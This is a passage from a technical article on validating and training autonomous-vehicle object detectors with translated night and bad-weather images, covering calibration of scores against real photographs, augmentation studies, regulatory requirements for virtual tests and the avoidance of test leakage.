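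The studies also used different statistics. Loiseau and colleagues correlated raw scores, without removing what the clear-weather score already predicts. A partial correlation does remove it, and their published figures allow a rough estimate. For night, generated and real scores correlate at 0.85, and clear-weather and real scores at below 0.43. The partial correlation must then be at least 0.81, however closely the clear-weather and generated scores are related. The generated night images therefore provide information about the models that the clear-weather test doesn't. In fog, the corresponding figures for Stable Diffusion 1.5 are 0.77 and 0.78, so the partial correlation could be zero.

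### Whether the same objects fail

Developers use the list of failures to decide what to fix, but scores and rankings don't show whether that list is right. Xu and colleagues found the same error in their real and translated night sets, where the detector missed a truck or detected only its lower half and labelled it a car. They suggest this happens because the headlights of the car carrying the camera light only the lower part of a tall vehicle. They give one example from each set but no count, so the examples show that a translated set can reveal a real kind of error, but not how often it does.

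The van's 200 restaged pairs allow a count. Suppose people can see the pedestrian in every image, and the detector gives these results.

| | Found in the real photograph | Missed in the real photograph |
|---|---|---|
| **Found in the translated image** | 139 | 21 |
| **Missed in the translated image** | 16 | 24 |

Recall is 80% on the translated images and 77.5% on the real ones, so the translated images give nearly the right score. They are much less accurate at showing which pedestrians the detector will miss. The detector missed 40 pedestrians in the translated images and 45 in the real ones, and 24 of these were the same. That overlap is 60% of the failures in the translated images and 53% of those in the real ones. It is still far larger than the overlap of about nine expected if the two sets of failures were unrelated.

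The 37 disagreements are worth inspecting one by one. If most of the 21 pedestrians missed only in real photographs are blurred, the translator is leaving out motion blur, and the tester can add it. If the 16 missed only in translated images have distorted legs, the developer can take them off the list of faults to fix. The tester should also group the failures by type, because translated images can reveal that the detector has trouble with pedestrians in dark coats far from a lamp, even if they don't correctly predict which individual pedestrians it will miss.

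### Calibrating with a small real sample

The same 200 pairs can correct the score from the large test. Suppose the detector finds 84% of the 4,000 pedestrians in the full translated set. In the pairs, recall is 2.5 points higher on the translated images than on the real ones, so the simplest correction gives 81.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about plus or minus 6 points. The 200 real photographs alone would give almost the same margin, because the detector's results for the same pedestrian in translated and real images don't agree closely enough for the correction to help.

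A weighted correction makes better use of the data:

R = r + w(T − t).

Here r is the recall on the 200 real photographs (77.5%), t the recall on their translated counterparts (80%), and T the recall on the full translated set (84%). The weight w measures how well a translated result predicts the real one. In the table, the detector found 160 pedestrians in the translated images and missed 40. In the real photographs, it found 139 of those 160 (87%) and 16 of those 40 (40%). The weight is the difference between these two shares, 0.47. The corrected recall is 77.5 + 0.47 × (84 − 80) = 79.4%, with a margin of about 5.2 points.

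The tester would need about 250 real photographs to reach that margin without translated images, so the 4,000 translated images added as much information about the score as 50 more real photographs. The correlation between the individual results is only 0.45 in this example. If it were 0.9, the 200 pairs and the translated set together would give the same margin as about 900 real photographs. A tester can calculate this gain after the first hundred pairs and then decide whether to improve the translator or spend the money on more real night photographs.

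A full calibration for the van could go as follows.

1. Before looking at any results, the tester fixes the largest acceptable gap between translated and real recall for each severity.
2. The tester draws the pairs at random, separately for lit streets and for headlights only, and labels both images in each pair by the same rules.
3. Half of the pairs serve to adjust the translator, for example its darkness and camera noise. The other half stay unused until the adjustments are finished.
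4. The tester computes the weighted correction and its margin from the unused half, for each severity.
5. The detector passes only if the lower end of the margin is above the pass mark. In the example, that is 79.4 − 5.2 = 74.2%, so the detector would fail a pass mark of 75%.
6. The tester repeats the calibration whenever the detector, the translator or the camera changes.

The third step matters because a setting's name or number may not correspond to any real severity. Test tracks with artificial rain have the same problem. In *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used about 10,000 measurements of real raindrops and 728 samples of sensor perception in real rain to judge which parts of an artificial shower were realistic. They sampled the shower at 45 points and found that, although it covered only 2.4 by 7.2 metres, some driving paths through it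 gave more balanced results than others.

The last step is necessary because a correction may not carry over from one detector to another. Li and colleagues mapped the combinations of weather and darkness in which each of their three detectors reached the required F1. Predictions of whether a detector would pass were wrong in 0.95% of cases when based on its own map and in 34.5% when based on another detector's map. With the same number of measurements, a shared map shifted up or down by a constant for each detector was wrong in 12.3% of cases. Subtracting a fixed number of points from every model's translated score would therefore be a poor correction.

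Li and colleagues predicted how a detector would perform on a new view of a road it had already travelled. When they added four tests on that view, the share of true failures wrongly predicted as passes fell from 22% to 16%. All these tests used edited photographs, and the researchers leave open whether the maps hold for natural weather on a new route.

### What vehicle regulators ask for

Regulators require similar evidence for virtual tests but leave manufacturers to justify the numbers. Under the EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 on EUR-Lex, manufacturers must choose measures for comparing simulation with reality, such as the detection rate, and justify the tolerance they allow between the two. They must also quantify the uncertainty of the results, add suitable safety margins and document the work in a "simulation handbook", which the approval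 authority may check with physical tests. An amendment in March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left these requirements unchanged. In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems, which also covers validated virtual test environments, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to the session reports published with GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the UN rules rely more on safety management, a documented safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass marks. Governments and manufacturers are also discussing virtual tests as an alternative to physical ones in other UN regulations, but GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility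 levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unsettled points. A translator that supplies night images for such a test would presumably count as part of the virtual test system. If the van drove itself, its developer would then have to submit the comparison with real photographs and the margin of error along with the 84% from the translated set.

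## Training models on translated images

A developer whose detector does badly at night can use translated images to train it as well as to test it. The developer keeps the van's 5,000 labelled photographs for testing and returns to the labelled daytime photographs that the detector first trained on. The translator turns some of these into night images, which keep the labels of their sources. The detector then trains on a mixture of night images and originals, because the van also drives by day. Afterwards, the developer tests the detector on real night photographs, and on real daytime ones to check that it has not got worse on them.

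Labels for pedestrians nobody can see unfairly lower recall in a test, but in training they also train the detector to report people in black patches, which leads to false alarms. The developer can have the training program ignore these boxes, so that it neither rewards nor penalises a detection there.

### Adding 3,511 translated nights

Xu and colleagues trained YOLOv5 on 3,511 daytime photographs of Californian highways and added growing numbers of night images generated by their CycleGAN. Without the generated images, the detector scored 0.205 mAP on real night photographs. With 3,511 of them, one for each daytime photograph, it scored 0.445, and its daytime score stayed about the same. They trained five detectors from scratch on each mixture, and the gain was many times larger than the variation among detectors trained on the same mixture.

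Adding 150 real night photographs to the daytime set raised the score to 0.379, and adding 150 translated ones raised it to 0.343, about four fifths of the improvement from the real photographs. The two overall scores differ by about as much as scores from repeated training runs do, but the gap is clearer for cars, where the scores were 0.382 ± 0.010 with real images and 0.344 ± 0.013 with translated ones.

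Each real photograph helps more than a translated image, but a translator can produce thousands of images with almost no extra work. The 3,511 translated images improved the model more than 150 real night photographs did, though the real ones alone gave almost three quarters as much improvement. The experiment couldn't test thousands of real night photographs because the whole labelled collection contained only 299. A developer with no labelled night images should probably label a few hundred before building a translator, especially as the final test needs some anyway.

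### Night and back to day

If every generated image in the training set shows night, the detector may come to rely on traces of the translator, such as regular noise, to detect cars at night. Real night photographs don't have these traces. To prevent this, Xu and colleagues translated each daytime photograph into night and back again, and added the resulting day images to the training set. The traces then occur in both day and night images, so they no longer indicate night.

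This raised the score on real nights from 0.445 to 0.450 and the daytime score from 0.643 to 0.655. Both gains are smaller than the usual variation between training runs, and the training set had also grown by half. When Xu and colleagues replaced the real daytime photographs with the round-trip images, the night score fell to 0.422. The drop came almost entirely from motorbikes, which are rare in the night photographs. The remedy does no visible harm, but these scores provide little evidence that it helps.

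A second experiment suggests that such traces can matter. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise a vehicle cutting in sharply ahead of the camera. They had no real training clips of this, so they generated some from label maps with pix2pixHD. When they pasted only the generated vehicle into real frames, the classifier got 56% of real test clips right, little better than guessing. When they used the whole generated frames, it got 76% right. They attribute this to the pasted vehicle differing in colour from its surroundings, which meant the classifier could rely on that difference instead of the motion. The test had only 11 cut-ins and 11 ordinary clips, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

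### How many real photographs a translated one replaces

Lin and colleagues measured how many real night photographs a set of translated images can match in training a vehicle detector. They trained the detector YOLO on 2,000 to 9,000 real night photographs and found how many gave the same average precision as the translated set, repeating each training run five times. A set of 9,000 images from AugGAN, which uses segmentation losses to keep objects in place, matched about 4,000 real photographs, and 9,000 from CycleGAN matched about 2,000. With all 25,104 of their daytime images translated, AugGAN matched 9,000 real photographs and CycleGAN between 4,000 and 4,500.

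On these figures, one real photograph is as useful for training as two or three AugGAN images, or four to six CycleGAN images. These ratios won't hold exactly for other projects, because both translators learned what night looks like from a simulator whose nights are not very dark. Lin and colleagues got better training images from translators that learned from the more realistic Grand Theft Auto.

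*Generative Semantic Domain Adaptation for Perception in Autonomous Driving*, by Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues, includes a control that the other two studies lack. They trained the detector RetinaNet on daytime images from BDD100K and added the same number of night images of three kinds: real ones, ones generated by the conditional GAN AttGAN, and daytime images darkened by raising each pixel value to a random power. The table gives mAP out of 100 on real night images at two image sizes.

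| Night images added | 256×256 pixels | 512×512 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7 | 9.2 |
| Real | 17.0 | 9.9 |
| AttGAN | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Darkened by formula | 9.7 | 8.9 |

Adding darkened images gave slightly worse results than adding nothing, so darkening alone did not help the detector. At the smaller size, AttGAN images gave about half the improvement that real night images did. AttGAN's apparent advantage at the larger size comes only from trucks. Real night images raised the score for cars from 19 to 25, compared with 21 for AttGAN, but lowered the score for trucks from 7.7 to 2.1 at night and from 12 to 4 in daylight. These drops look more like the result of a faulty training run than an effect of real photographs.

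The snow results are closer together. At the smaller size, the detector scored 14.3 without snow images, 15.3 with real ones, 15.7 with AttGAN's and 12.7 with a filter that blends in random flakes. The test set mixed clear and snowy photographs, which dilutes any effect. Mukherjee and colleagues also trained their snow translator on artificial falling flakes, because BDD100K has few snow images and many of those look much like clear ones. The translator therefore had no examples of how snow settles on a road.

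### Night, or just more variety

Translated images might help only because they make the training set more varied. In *Vision in adverse weather*, Teeti, Muşat and colleagues (2022) produced data that can separate this effect from the benefit of simulating night. They trained five detectors to find the blue and yellow cones that mark a track for driverless racing cars. One CycleGAN learned to simulate night from a YouTube video of a ride through London, and another learned to simulate water droplets on the lens. The table gives mAP on real photographs taken on the track after sunset.

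| Detector | Sunny only | With translated night | With translated droplets | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3-tiny | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| Scaled YOLOv4 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.66 |
| YOLOv5s | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.23 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| EfficientDet | 0.24 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The droplet images are a control, since they add variety but no darkness. Training on them raised the night score by about 8 points on average, while training on the night images raised it by about 33. Most of the gain at night therefore came from something specific to the night images, even though the translator had never trained on racetrack images.

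Training on translated droplet images made no difference on average when detectors were tested on real photographs taken with a wet lens, while training on translated night images added about 5 points. The translated droplet images were also further from their real counterparts, with an FID of 138 compared with 84 for night. Any improvement on the wet-lens photographs seems to have come from more varied training images.

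When trained on both kinds of image, four detectors gained an average of 43 points at night, but EfficientDet gained one, compared with 31 when trained on night images alone. Each combination has one score and no measure of spread, so it is unclear whether EfficientDet trains poorly on the mixture or one run went badly. Either way, developers can't assume that a training set that helps one detector will help another.

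Style transfer gives stronger evidence for the value of variety. It combines the content of one image with the style of another, which need not show any weather. In *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019), the styles came from randomly chosen paintings, and the detector trained on the restyled photographs, either alone or with the originals. *Robust Object Detection in Challenging Weather Conditions* (2024), by Gupta, Kotlyar and colleagues, compared style transfer with GANs and hand-written weather effects on BDD100K. According to Ruck and colleagues, style transfer gave the best detection of the three in real bad weather because it changed the structure of scenes less than the GANs did. However, Gupta and colleagues' best detector overall had trained on real photographs from all kinds of weather.

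*A-BDD* (2024) notes that no known augmentation method improves robustness consistently across datasets and conditions. Results from newer generators are mixed. *Time to Shine* (Rothmeier et al., 2024) reports that fine-tuning on bad-weather images made with the text-to-image model Midjourney significantly improved detection in harsh weather. But in Li, Tan and Tan's 2026 comparison, images from the diffusion editor InstructPix2Pix made a detector worse at finding traffic lights at night, as did images from the GANs. Automatic labelling, as in Gohari and colleagues' work with SAM3, is a new alternative to translation that lets a detector train on real images, with the actual darkness, blur and traffic of the target conditions.

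### Training on the hardest night

The studies so far used whatever night the translator produced. A translator with a style code can produce many, and the developer can train on the one that the detector handles worst. Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020), in *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, write this as

min_w E[ max_{δ ∈ Δ} ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ].

Here x is a source image with label y, G is the translator, δ is the style code and Δ is the set of allowed codes. The loss ℓ measures the error of the network with weights w. The inner part searches for the code whose image gives the highest loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on that image. If G adds δ to the pixels and Δ contains only tiny changes, this becomes ordinary adversarial training.

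Robey and colleagues mostly used MUNIT as the translator, with a code of eight numbers. A code can also be a single number. In *Attribute-Controlled Traffic Data Augmentation Using Conditional Generative Models*, Mukherjee, Joshi and colleagues changed one value step by step from night to day, and the tail lights in the images dimmed as the sky cleared.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Robey and colleagues tried three approximations. All three also include the original image in the loss, with a weight the developer sets.

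- Model-based robust training draws k sets of random codes and trains on the set with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training starts from one code and changes it in k small steps, each in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
- Model-based data augmentation doesn't search at all. It trains on k random versions of every image.

The tests covered classifiers of traffic signs, house numbers and everyday objects. On signs in snow, a classifier trained only on clear images was right 52.0% of the time. The three methods, in the order listed, used unlabeled snow images and reached 74.0%, 72.3% and 74.5%. A translator could also help with images unlike those it had learned from. One trained to darken a German collection of signs raised accuracy on a different collection's dark images from 47.6% to 73.0%.

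Searching for the worst code helped surprisingly little. Across seven changes of lighting and weather, the first method never differed from random versions by more than 2.5 points. This may be because the published algorithm chooses codes for a whole batch at once. It draws a code for each image, adds up the losses, and keeps the set of codes with the highest total. In a batch of 64 images, easy and hard codes largely cancel, so the worst of ten sets is only about 0.2 standard deviations harder than average for a typical image. Choosing the worst of ten codes separately for each image would raise that to about 1.5. The step-by-step search does adjust each code separately, and its results varied far more, from 14 points better than the first method to 19 points worse.

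For the van, several random night versions of each photograph are therefore a sensible start, and a search is worth adding only if it improves the score on real nights. Developers can also apply translators in sequence. Robey and colleagues trained one for contrast and another for fog, applied both to the same images, and raised accuracy on pictures with both changes from 8.4% to 23.2%. A developer who has photographs of night and of rain, but none of rainy nights, could combine translators in the same way. The experiments used pictures of single objects, and some of the weather was artificial, so the gains on whole streets may be smaller.

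### What a guarantee over style codes covers

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learned the range of possible changes from matched photographs. Their data included about a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 different lights. They trained a variational autoencoder to turn one photograph of a scene into another, with a code z that describes the change. The set of possible versions of a photograph x is then

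S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε},

where g is the generator and the radius ε limits how unusual the lighting may be.

They used this set to train a segmenter that labels each pixel with a material, such as fabric or paper. The table gives the percentage of pixels it labelled correctly. The last column gives this percentage under the worst lighting found by a search within the largest radius.

| Training images | Real photographs, varied lighting | Worst generated lighting |
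|---|---|---|
| One fixed lighting | 37.2 | 14.9 |
| Real photographs under all the lights | 45.2 | 27.1 |
| Random generated lighting | 41.5 | 24.7 |
| Worst generated lighting | 41.7 | 35.4 |

Training on the worst lighting gave the best worst-case result, but training on real photographs gave the highest score on real photographs. For a developer who wants a higher score on ordinary nights, real photographs are the better choice if enough labelled ones exist.

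A search can miss the worst code, so Wong and Kolter also calculated guarantees. They used randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the code thousands of times and takes the network's most common answer. If that answer wins by a large enough margin, a theorem guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that it would also be the most common answer for every code within a certain radius. For lighting, they could guarantee the answer for 12.4% of pixels at a radius that covers half of the lighting changes.

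Such a guarantee has the form "for every δ in Δ, the network's answer for G(x, δ) is correct". It doesn't cover a real night photograph that G can't produce from any allowed code. In Wong and Kolter's tests on small pictures with 12 artificial corruptions, codes within a radius of 5 could produce blur and compression but not fog, frost or snow. The network with the widest guarantees was guaranteed correct on 39% of pictures at a radius of 3.9 and on none at 10.2. Someone who read only "guaranteed robust to learned corruptions" might think that snow was included.

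The guarantee does not cover a photograph that the generator can only approximate. The lighting generator could reproduce unseen photographs with a mean squared error of 0.006. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, each pixel is typically off by about 20 brightness levels out of 256. Adversarial perturbations much smaller than that can change a network's answer. In the van example, if the translator never produces motion blur, checking any number of codes gives no guarantee for a blurred photograph of a pedestrian taken from a moving vehicle.

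A network may still do well on images outside the range of G. In one of Robey and colleagues' experiments, the translator learned to produce snow of strength 2 on a scale of 5. At strength 5, a classifier trained using this translator was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 60.9% for one trained on labelled images of strength 2. These figures come from particular test images and don't guarantee similar results on others.

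The range of G can also be too wide. At the largest radius, the worst lighting that Wong and Kolter found began to cast dark shadows over objects. A search for the hardest night will likewise tend to select codes that hide the pedestrian, and training on those images will teach the detector to find people who aren't visible. The developer should restrict Δ to codes whose images pass the checks for test images, and drop the labels of anyone the darkness hides.

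### Keeping the training translator out of the test

A detector trained on a translator's images learns the translator's artifacts as well as what night looks like. If the same translator makes the test images, both kinds of learning raise the score. Suppose the van's detector finds 60% of pedestrians on real nights and 62% in images from translator A. After training on other images from A, it finds 75% on real nights and 88% in A's test images. A developer who tested only on A's images would report a gain of 26 points, although the gain on real nights is 15.

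Mukherjee and colleagues tested classifiers on the worst of ten random night versions of each image, generated by an AttGAN. A classifier trained on AttGAN's night images scored 29.5%, and one trained on real night images scored 15.0%. The first may be more robust to darkness, or it may only have adapted to AttGAN's images. Wong and Kolter's worst-case results have the same limitation, because the same generator produced both the hardest training images and the test images.

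Leakage can also occur before the final test. Teeti and colleagues tested on real photographs, but the images they used to track progress during training came from the same two CycleGANs as the training images. A developer who used such images to choose between saved versions of a detector would tend to pick the one best adapted to the translator. A small set of real night photographs is better for making that choice.

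The developer should also divide the photographs by drive before translating any of them. Otherwise, the day version of a street may end up in the training set and its night version in the test set, and the detector may recognise the street. The translator should not be trained on photographs from the test drives either. Robey and colleagues kept all test images away from both the translator and the classifier. If the developer wants a translated test set as well as a real one, they should make it with a different kind of translator from the one used for the training images, for example a renderer if the training images came from a CycleGAN.

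### Why drift does more harm in a test

Night images from Xu and colleagues' CycleGAN gave misleading scores for individual classes when used for testing, but training on them more than doubled the overall score on real night images. Xu and colleagues think that differences in content matter less in training because the network goes through the images many times in batches. But repetition alone can't correct a mismatch, and the different ways that testing and training use the images explain more of the result.

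Suppose the translator erases 5% of pedestrians and leaves bare pavement inside their boxes. In a test, a detector that would have found 80% of the pedestrians now finds 76%, a relative drop of the full 5%. In training, the detector receives a few hundred patches of bare pavement labelled "person" among hundreds of thousands of patches labelled correctly. "No person" is still the most accurate answer for bare pavement, so the wrong labels have little influence.

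Flaws that occur in every image don't cancel out this way. If the translator never lights a car's tail lamps, the detector learns nothing about lit ones. But a developer who tests on real night photographs will see the damage and can remove the translated images from the training set. If the test images themselves have drifted, the developer can't tell from the score.
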